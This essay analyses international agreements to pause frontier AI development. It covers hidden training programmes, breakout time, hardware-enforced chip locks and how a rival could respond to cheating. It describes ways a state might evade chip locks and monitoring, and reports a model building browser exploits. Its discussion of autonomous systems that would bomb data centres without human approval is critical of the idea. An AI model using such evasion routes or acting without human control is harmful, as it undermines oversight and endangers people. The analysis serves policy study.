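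The follower in today's race also learns from the leader. Once a company releases a model, competitors know what is possible, can query the model as often as they like and can train their own models on its answers. This kind of diffusion supplies most of the follower's early progress in Gan's model, but there the follower is the cheat, learning from a leader that has stopped. An honest state overtaken by a secret programme would get much less help, because the programme releases nothing, and would have to make more of the discoveries itself.

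The gap between the two countries may also differ from the gap in public scores. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. American companies could therefore be further ahead than their released models indicate, and Chinese companies may be holding back models too.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A head start becomes more valuable if the cheater can use each new model to build the next one faster. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research has grown stronger during 2026, but much of it comes from AI companies or from data they will not publish.

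Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress, plausibly because of AI rather than extra computing power. METR had already been investigating the company for a few months, with access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,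 as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra worked out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress:

1. Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
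2. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra therefore puts the current figure at perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

The second step depends heavily on the equal weighting, but it shows why a large gain for individual researchers produces a much smaller gain in overall progress, especially for a programme short of chips.

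Smaller experiments are easier to check. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If a state broke an agreement, its researchers could similarly be using new models while the honest state's researchers still had the old ones.

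The pilot's task suits AI well, because a computer can check whether a script runs faster. Epoch AI found that measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might not extend to other work. Much of AI research is programming, so uneven improvement could still speed it up considerably, though it would help less with choosing an entirely new direction.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large gain. The shortage could still slow progress later, when researchers, human or AI, have more ideas than they have chips to test.

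### What a hidden programme would lack

A secret programme would run into that shortage early. Koopmanschap and Barten thought nobody could rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. By their figures, the largest such site would draw about 100 megawatts. Based on Shavit's estimates of H100 performance, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 3.7 months on 100,000 H100s and about three years on 10,000.

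The smaller site would be too slow for such a run, because Parshall estimates that a run is not worth continuing beyond about 4.5 months at today's rate of improvement. The larger one could finish in time, but the run would use all its chips. Developers also need chips to test ideas before a run and to operate the finished model, particularly if they want thousands of copies of it doing research.

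A shortage of chips would reduce the value of the head start. In Gan's model, research speed doubles only when computing power quadruples, so a secret programme with a sixteenth of a leading company's chips would work at a quarter of the company's speed. A year of cheating would yield only three months of normal progress, which is a 1.8-fold gain on METR's trend instead of a tenfold one. The cheat could go faster by altering chips in its declared data centres, but it would have to avoid detection by the inspectors and power meters there.

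The value of a head start also depends on which country cheats. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If each country put all its chips into one programme, Gan's rule would make the American programme about 2.7 times as fast. Suppose China secretly gained six months of progress at its own full speed before both began to race openly. The United States would catch up in about three and a half months. If the United States had cheated instead, China would keep falling further behind, however quickly it responded.

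These limits matter much less to a state that breaks the agreement by using a model it already has.

### Would a lead of a few months settle the contest?

Everyone in this debate can accept that a country would gain something by cheating. They disagree about whether its rival could still recover, and therefore about when it would be too late to respond.

Those who fear a quick and final victory expect AI to speed up AI research. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The first state to build it might use it against its rival's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes worries that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build an impenetrable missile defence.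 Either would remove the reserve of nuclear weapons that made delay tolerable during the Cold War.

Compounding would also change what a response achieves. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes a quarter less time than the one before.

| Head start | Growth if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if each doubling is a quarter faster than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
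| 6 months | 3.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | About 75 times |

The two paths hardly differ for the first six months, after which the accelerating one rises faster. Suppose the honest state restarts after six months and follows the same path as the cheat. With steady doublings, the cheat's models keep a horizon 3.2 times as long as the honest state's. With accelerating doublings, the ratio grows from 3.7 to about 20 over the next six months. Restarting would hold the delay at exactly six months but would not restore the honest state's position. The accelerating path could not continue for long, since the doublings would become infinitely fast by month 15. Chips, electricity or a lack of new ideas would have to slow it down, and nobody knows at what level.

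The data show some sign of acceleration. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own computer code after their initial training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. These figures come from one company, measure one kind of text, and cover less than a year of faster progress.

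The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the view of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They argue that even if AI's capabilities improve quickly, its effects on society will take decades because people and organisations can only change so fast.

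For a cheating state, then, a better model is only the start of a long process. Even if the model designed a perfect missile defence in a week, the state would still have to build the radars and interceptors, test them and train people to use them. Large Soviet radars took five to seven years to build, and satellites could see them. AI might shorten that time, but construction would still give a rival that had missed the training run a second chance to notice the cheating. The rival could also prepare countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some of these. They also cite other writers who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

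The slower view is weakest for cyberattacks, which need no factories and few people. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state with a secret lead in this skill could use it within days. It is much less clear that the state could gain a lasting advantage that way, since its rival can repair computers, disconnect them or retaliate.

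Judging by measurements of how fast models improve, a head start of six months already looks substantial. But these measurements are very little help in estimating how fast a state can turn a better model into power over another state, and both sides of that debate rely mostly on argument. The record of earlier military technologies favours the view that this would happen slowly, unless AI can remove the delays that those technologies met.

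### What each view means for warning

If the fast view is right and the window is six months, a state that needs five months to decide and restart would need usable evidence within one month. Power meters and frequent chip inspections might provide it in a declared data centre. A memory record that exposes a training run within 30 days of its end would probably come too late, and so would most searches for hidden buildings. If a three-month lead were enough, even immediate detection would not help that state unless it could respond faster.

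On the slow view, the window might be three years. The same state would then have up to 31 months to find the evidence. Parshall's two-year search for hidden sites would be fast enough, and inspectors could check fewer chips and learn fewer secrets. Some of the slower American responses of the Cold War would also have fitted within three years, though the United States took eleven years to answer Russia's cruise missile, which would have been too long.

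Better measurement of AI models would only partly narrow this range, because the window's length also depends on how the cheat intends to use its lead. Stealing secrets through cyberattacks, equipping an army with autonomous weapons and neutralising a nuclear arsenal would take very different amounts of time.

### Why AI has no agreed breakout time

Negotiators could calculate Iran's breakout time from its uranium and centrifuges. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that inspectors can use such a calculation to decide how often to visit, but that there is nothing like a mature science of predicting improvements in AI. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the relationship between computing power and performance is poorly understood.

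Inspectors could calculate something like a breakout time for AI. By the figures above, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s would need 3.7 months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. In this calculation, the number of chips corresponds to the number of centrifuges, and the number of operations to the amount of uranium. But the amount of uranium a bomb needs changes little from year to year, while developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If training methods became twice as efficient, the same hidden chips could produce the same model in less than two months, so inspectors who counted every chip correctly could still get the breakout time wrong.

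The calculation also has no agreed endpoint. A nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, but governments have not agreed which AI capability would give one side a lead its rival could not close. A time horizon of a month might be decisive in one kind of conflict and irrelevant in another. The two governments might also disagree out of self-interest, since the one that wanted lighter inspections would argue for a distant endpoint.

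Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse respond to this uncertainty by preferring chips that block forbidden computations, so that safety depends less on reacting in time. That helps only if the blocking works against a great power with physical control of the chips, and engineers have not yet shown that it does. Negotiators who rely on warning could instead choose a cautious figure for the window and revise it as models and methods improve. They would need to revise it often, because at the rate METR measured, time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

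## What a rival could do after the alarm

Inspections can shorten only the time it takes to detect cheating. After the alarm, the injured state still has to respond, and how long that takes depends on its preparations and on how the chips covered by the agreement work.

### From the alarm to a trained model

A government with evidence of tampering has to judge the evidence, decide what to do, free its chips for the forbidden work, bring back staff and data, and train a model. No state has done this for AI, so there is no record of how long it takes.

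Judging whether a state has cheated may be slow because the evidence is open to dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, contrasts AI cheating with a missile launch. Radar can detect a launch, but learning of AI cheating would be like hearing about a launch from a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, suggests borrowing challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that suspected a hidden data centre could ask for inspectors to visit it. An inspection might settle the matter in days, unless the accused government stalled.

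Deciding how to respond to an alarm takes longer if the two sides haven't agreed how to handle disputes. According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying each other's computing power. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's authors replied that improvised bargaining, backed by shared information about each side's research, would still improve on the present. Even if it would, improvising uses up the time that an early alarm was supposed to provide.

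Staff could be a bigger obstacle than chips for a rival trying to restart AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would gather AI chips in monitored facilities and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. A government could take back its chips by sending the inspectors home, but its researchers would have spent years on other work, and their code and training data would be out of date.

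Training might be fairly quick, because the honest state can use its whole declared fleet, while a hidden programme has only the chips it managed to conceal. At the speeds used earlier for hidden sites, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 3.7 months on 100,000 H100s. A great power that put a million H100s on the same run would need about 11 days, if they worked together as efficiently. Most of the response delay therefore probably comes before training starts.

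### Why a stronger lock can give a weaker warning

Under a verification-only agreement, freeing the chips takes almost no time, because nothing in them blocks the forbidden work.

A chip-enforced agreement is harder to leave. Aarne and Petrie describe a possible design in which each chip carries software that contains the current rules and accepts new rules only if every "approver" has signed them with a secret key. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. Each version of the software expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version shuts down.

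Suppose two states must both approve lifting the limits on either one's chips, and one has secretly found a way around the limits on its own. If the other discovers this and wants to lift its limits too, it needs the cheat's signature, and the cheat can refuse. If it does, the honest state still can't use its chips for the forbidden work, while the cheat can do that work on its altered chips.

If extending the old software also takes both signatures, the cheating state can wait for its rival's chips to expire and shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers, or even a single one, extend the current version. That would keep the honest state's chips running, but still under the old limits. It would also let either state cheat after both had signed stricter rules, by secretly extending the old ones and continuing to use them in some of its data centres.

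The honest state can also try to break the locks on its own chips, which the cheating state may have spent years learning to do, or it can manufacture chips without locks, which is slow.

The following invented figures illustrate how much this could matter. They split the five-month response from earlier examples into parts and assume that breaking the locks takes six months, during which the state can also reassemble its staff.

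| Step (months) | Verification-only | Chip-enforced, cheat refuses to sign | Verification-only, prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Free the chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reassemble staff and data | 2 | Done during the 6 months | 0.5 |
| Train | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Response delay** | **5** | **9** | **3** |
| Evidence needed, if the window is 10 months | Before month 5 | Before month 1 | Before month 7 |

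If the window were only six months, the state with locked chips would be too late even if it discovered the tampering on the first day.

But locks also slow the cheating state down. If its engineers have to open every enclosure by hand and can alter 100 chips a day, they need more than three months for 10,000 chips. That gives the honest state more time to notice, and it may be able to copy the method once inspectors find an altered chip. The danger is a software flaw that lets the cheating state unlock its whole fleet at once. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out such a flaw, and they think fear of one could keep states from signing.

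They conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, provided that verified compliance is enough to address the dangers. They make an exception for violations that would let a state do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. In those cases, it would be better to block the computation than to report it. Because reports would arrive in nearly real time, the state would have perhaps a few hours to do either, which they considered implausible in 2025. That judgement would need to be reassessed if an agreement let computing power accumulate for a decade.

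### Preparing to restart

Negotiators could take away the cheat's veto by writing a release clause into the agreement. Each government might, for example, hold a key that unlocked its own chips and automatically notified the other side when used. But either government could then leave the agreement whenever it liked, and chip enforcement is attractive partly because it prevents sudden withdrawal. With release keys, the locks would still restrain companies and thieves.

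Treaties usually require a state to give notice before it leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of older treaties and recommends terms for an AI agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

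Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal with an outside competitor in mind. In the scenario, a country that never signed the treaty acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories could withdraw before the newcomer's was ready. By comparison, START required six months' notice and New START three.

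The same clause works less well against a member that cheats in secret, because only the honest state would wait out the notice period. In the invented example, a state under a verification-only agreement would spend a month judging the evidence, a month deciding, four months waiting and a month training, which would raise its response delay from five months to seven. So an agreement that relies on response in kind needs a separate clause that lets an injured party suspend its own limits at once. The notice period would still apply to states that want to leave for other reasons.

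A government can also keep its suspended programme ready to restart. It could store training data and tested code, update them regularly, and employ its researchers on permitted safety work so that they stay together. American experience with nuclear test readiness suggests that related work preserves skills better than storing equipment.

A state planning to cheat would also want an intact team, a current data set and a detailed plan for a forbidden training run, so inspectors who find these cannot tell from them what the government intends. The problem is worse under a chip-enforced agreement, because preparing to restart means studying how to defeat the chips' locks. Aarne and Petrie count private research of that kind among the less serious forms of non-cooperation. The two governments could reduce suspicion by declaring their reserve teams and keeping them the same size, although each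 would then know how quickly the other could break out.

An expiry date creates a similar problem. Finke notes that AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the final months to prepare for a rapid expansion. In the fifth year, a rival might not be able to tell whether companies were preparing to restart lawfully or a government was about to start early.

Finally, a government could settle part of the decision in advance. A legislature might authorise the executive to resume training if inspectors confirmed that, say, more than 5,000 chips were missing, which would save weeks of debate after the alarm. Making the response automatic would be reckless with present methods, because a single false alarm from a power meter could end the agreement.

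### Plan A and the problem of stored computing power

The more computing power the two sides have when an agreement fails, the faster the race that follows. The AI Futures Project tried to solve this problem in Plan A, published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

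In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development but keep building data centres. The extra computing power lets developers use safer, less efficient methods, but it is also "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

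Nobody has tested whether the fivefold rule holds over such a large range, and a shortage of something other than chips could slow the process. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a response that takes months would come too late, and the violations that Aarne and Petrie thought implausible become possible.

Plan A is meant to prevent either country from keeping the new computing power if the deal breaks down. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on "cold storage", an agreed reserve of chips that reflected the balance of power before the deal. Each country's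 chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the aim was to return to roughly the situation before the deal.

Under these terms, a state could still respond in kind, but only with its old chips. Forethought doubts that the plan would achieve even that. A cheat might copy its new model and research out of the data centres before anyone destroyed them, and the other state might not want to destroy them. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. In cold storage, the shares would be 80 and 8 per cent. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, China's computing power would fall from more than half of its rival's to a tenth. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories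 and robots, on which most of their economies would by then depend.

This is a serious weakness, because a threat deters only if carrying it out leaves the injured state better off than doing nothing or racing. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. The decision would then take almost no time, but a false alarm could devastate two economies. Such a system would also be hard to reconcile with the principle that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said Trump and Xi had accepted in Shenzhen.

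It would be simpler to stop adding chips. Forethought leans towards starting there while allowing slow improvements in software, because governments can build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. But better software, unlike a warehouse of chips, can leak to a secret project.

How an agreement ends matters even if nobody cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within ten years. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or coming close enough to force a response, at around 20 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, but they fit the history of New START, which both governments allowed to expire.

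### Would the injured state really restart?

If racing is dangerous enough, a threat to restart may be a bluff, and the cheat may know it.

Gan gives a condition for when the threat is believable. After a timely alarm, restarting is better than waiting if

**(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y**

The left side is what the injured state can expect to recover by restarting. Z is the value of controlling the future, χ is the share of control the state would have after an open race, and p₂ is the risk of catastrophe if both states race. The right side is what it would lose by restarting: the extra expense of racing (c) over staying paused (d), plus the danger added when the risk of catastrophe rises from p₁ with one state racing to p₂ with both. Y is the value of survival apart from any control.

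In the main example, Z is 4, χ is one half, and the risk is 20 per cent with one state racing and 40 per cent with both. The left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. Racing costs 0.6 more than pausing (0.8 against 0.2), the second racer adds 0.2 to the risk, and Y is 1, so the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The left side is larger, so the state does better to restart. With everything else unchanged, restarting stops being the better choice once the risk of a two-sided race exceeds 53 per cent.

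Plan A's assumptions are well past that point. In the scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause would have an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The left side then falls to 0.4, less than the 0.6 that racing adds in costs alone. The leader would rather keep waiting than race, and Gan finds that no amount of monitoring could then deter cheating.

The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of the pause, because safety research done during those months makes a race less dangerous. In the model, a year of such research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. At the assumed cost of monitoring, both states would support the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

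The objection is therefore strong when people believe the danger is extreme, which is also when they have most reason to want an agreement. But a race would endanger the cheat as well as its rival, and fear of starting one may be enough to restrain it. Aarne and Petrie make this point about verification-only agreements. Because both sides still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, a breakdown could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race, and that prospect makes each government less willing to cause a breakdown.

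Whether fear deters a cheat depends on what it expects its rival to do. A high p₂ frightens it if it expects a race. If it expects its rival to hold back, it faces only p₁, the risk of going ahead alone. In Gan's main example, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheat and compliance 2.5. The risk of going ahead alone would have to rise from 20 per cent to more than 34 per cent before a cheat that was sure nobody would respond did better by complying.

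Governments also disagree about risk, and the government that worries least is the most likely to cheat. A cheat with a large lead could also slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. Aarne and Petrie concede that their model leaves out this option and so overstates how well fear sustains an agreement. Mutual fear usefully supports response in kind, but it is weakest against a government that worries little about the risk and thinks it can get far ahead.

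### Responses short of a race

In the models, the injured state can only race or wait. Real governments have more options, and some of these shorten the response delay because they are easier to approve.

A state could first demand repairs to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught in a small violation could win back some trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. If chips needed regular licences to run, other states could also refuse licences for any that had gone missing. That would disable those chips, as long as their locks were intact, without restricting the cheat's other chips. These measures suit a breach that has not yet produced much of a lead. They are less convincing once a secret data centre has been discovered, since inspectors who missed one may have missed others.

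The state could also match the violation without abandoning every limit. If the agreement capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations and the cheat had completed one of 10²⁶, the state could raise its own cap to 10²⁶ and keep the safety tests and inspections. That would restore most of its position at less risk than an open race, and it would give the cheat a reason to stop there. But the state would have to know roughly how large the violation was, and the power meters that reveal training most quickly do not measure how capable the resulting model is.

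A rival could prepare its defences without building a more dangerous model. With early warning, it could repair its most important software, disconnect vital systems from the internet, and disperse the submarines and missile launchers that a more capable AI might help an enemy find. The United States relied on other defences when it chose not to rebuild its germ weapons. For AI, such preparation helps most against a cheat that wants to exploit a short lead, and least against one whose lead keeps growing. The rival could also do safety research, which in Gan's model makes a later restart less dangerous and the threat of one more believable.

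A rival could also sabotage the cheat's project instead of relying on an institution to impose a penalty or responding in kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI before it succeeded. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also allows its members to disrupt the development of superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure fail. A saboteur does not have to spend months reassembling its own programme, and it avoids the danger of adding a second racer. But it must know where the project is and act before the cheat copies the finished model elsewhere. Even then, a cyberattack might only delay the project. Sabotage could therefore give a government time for another response, but relying on it alone to avoid a race would mean accepting a risk of war.
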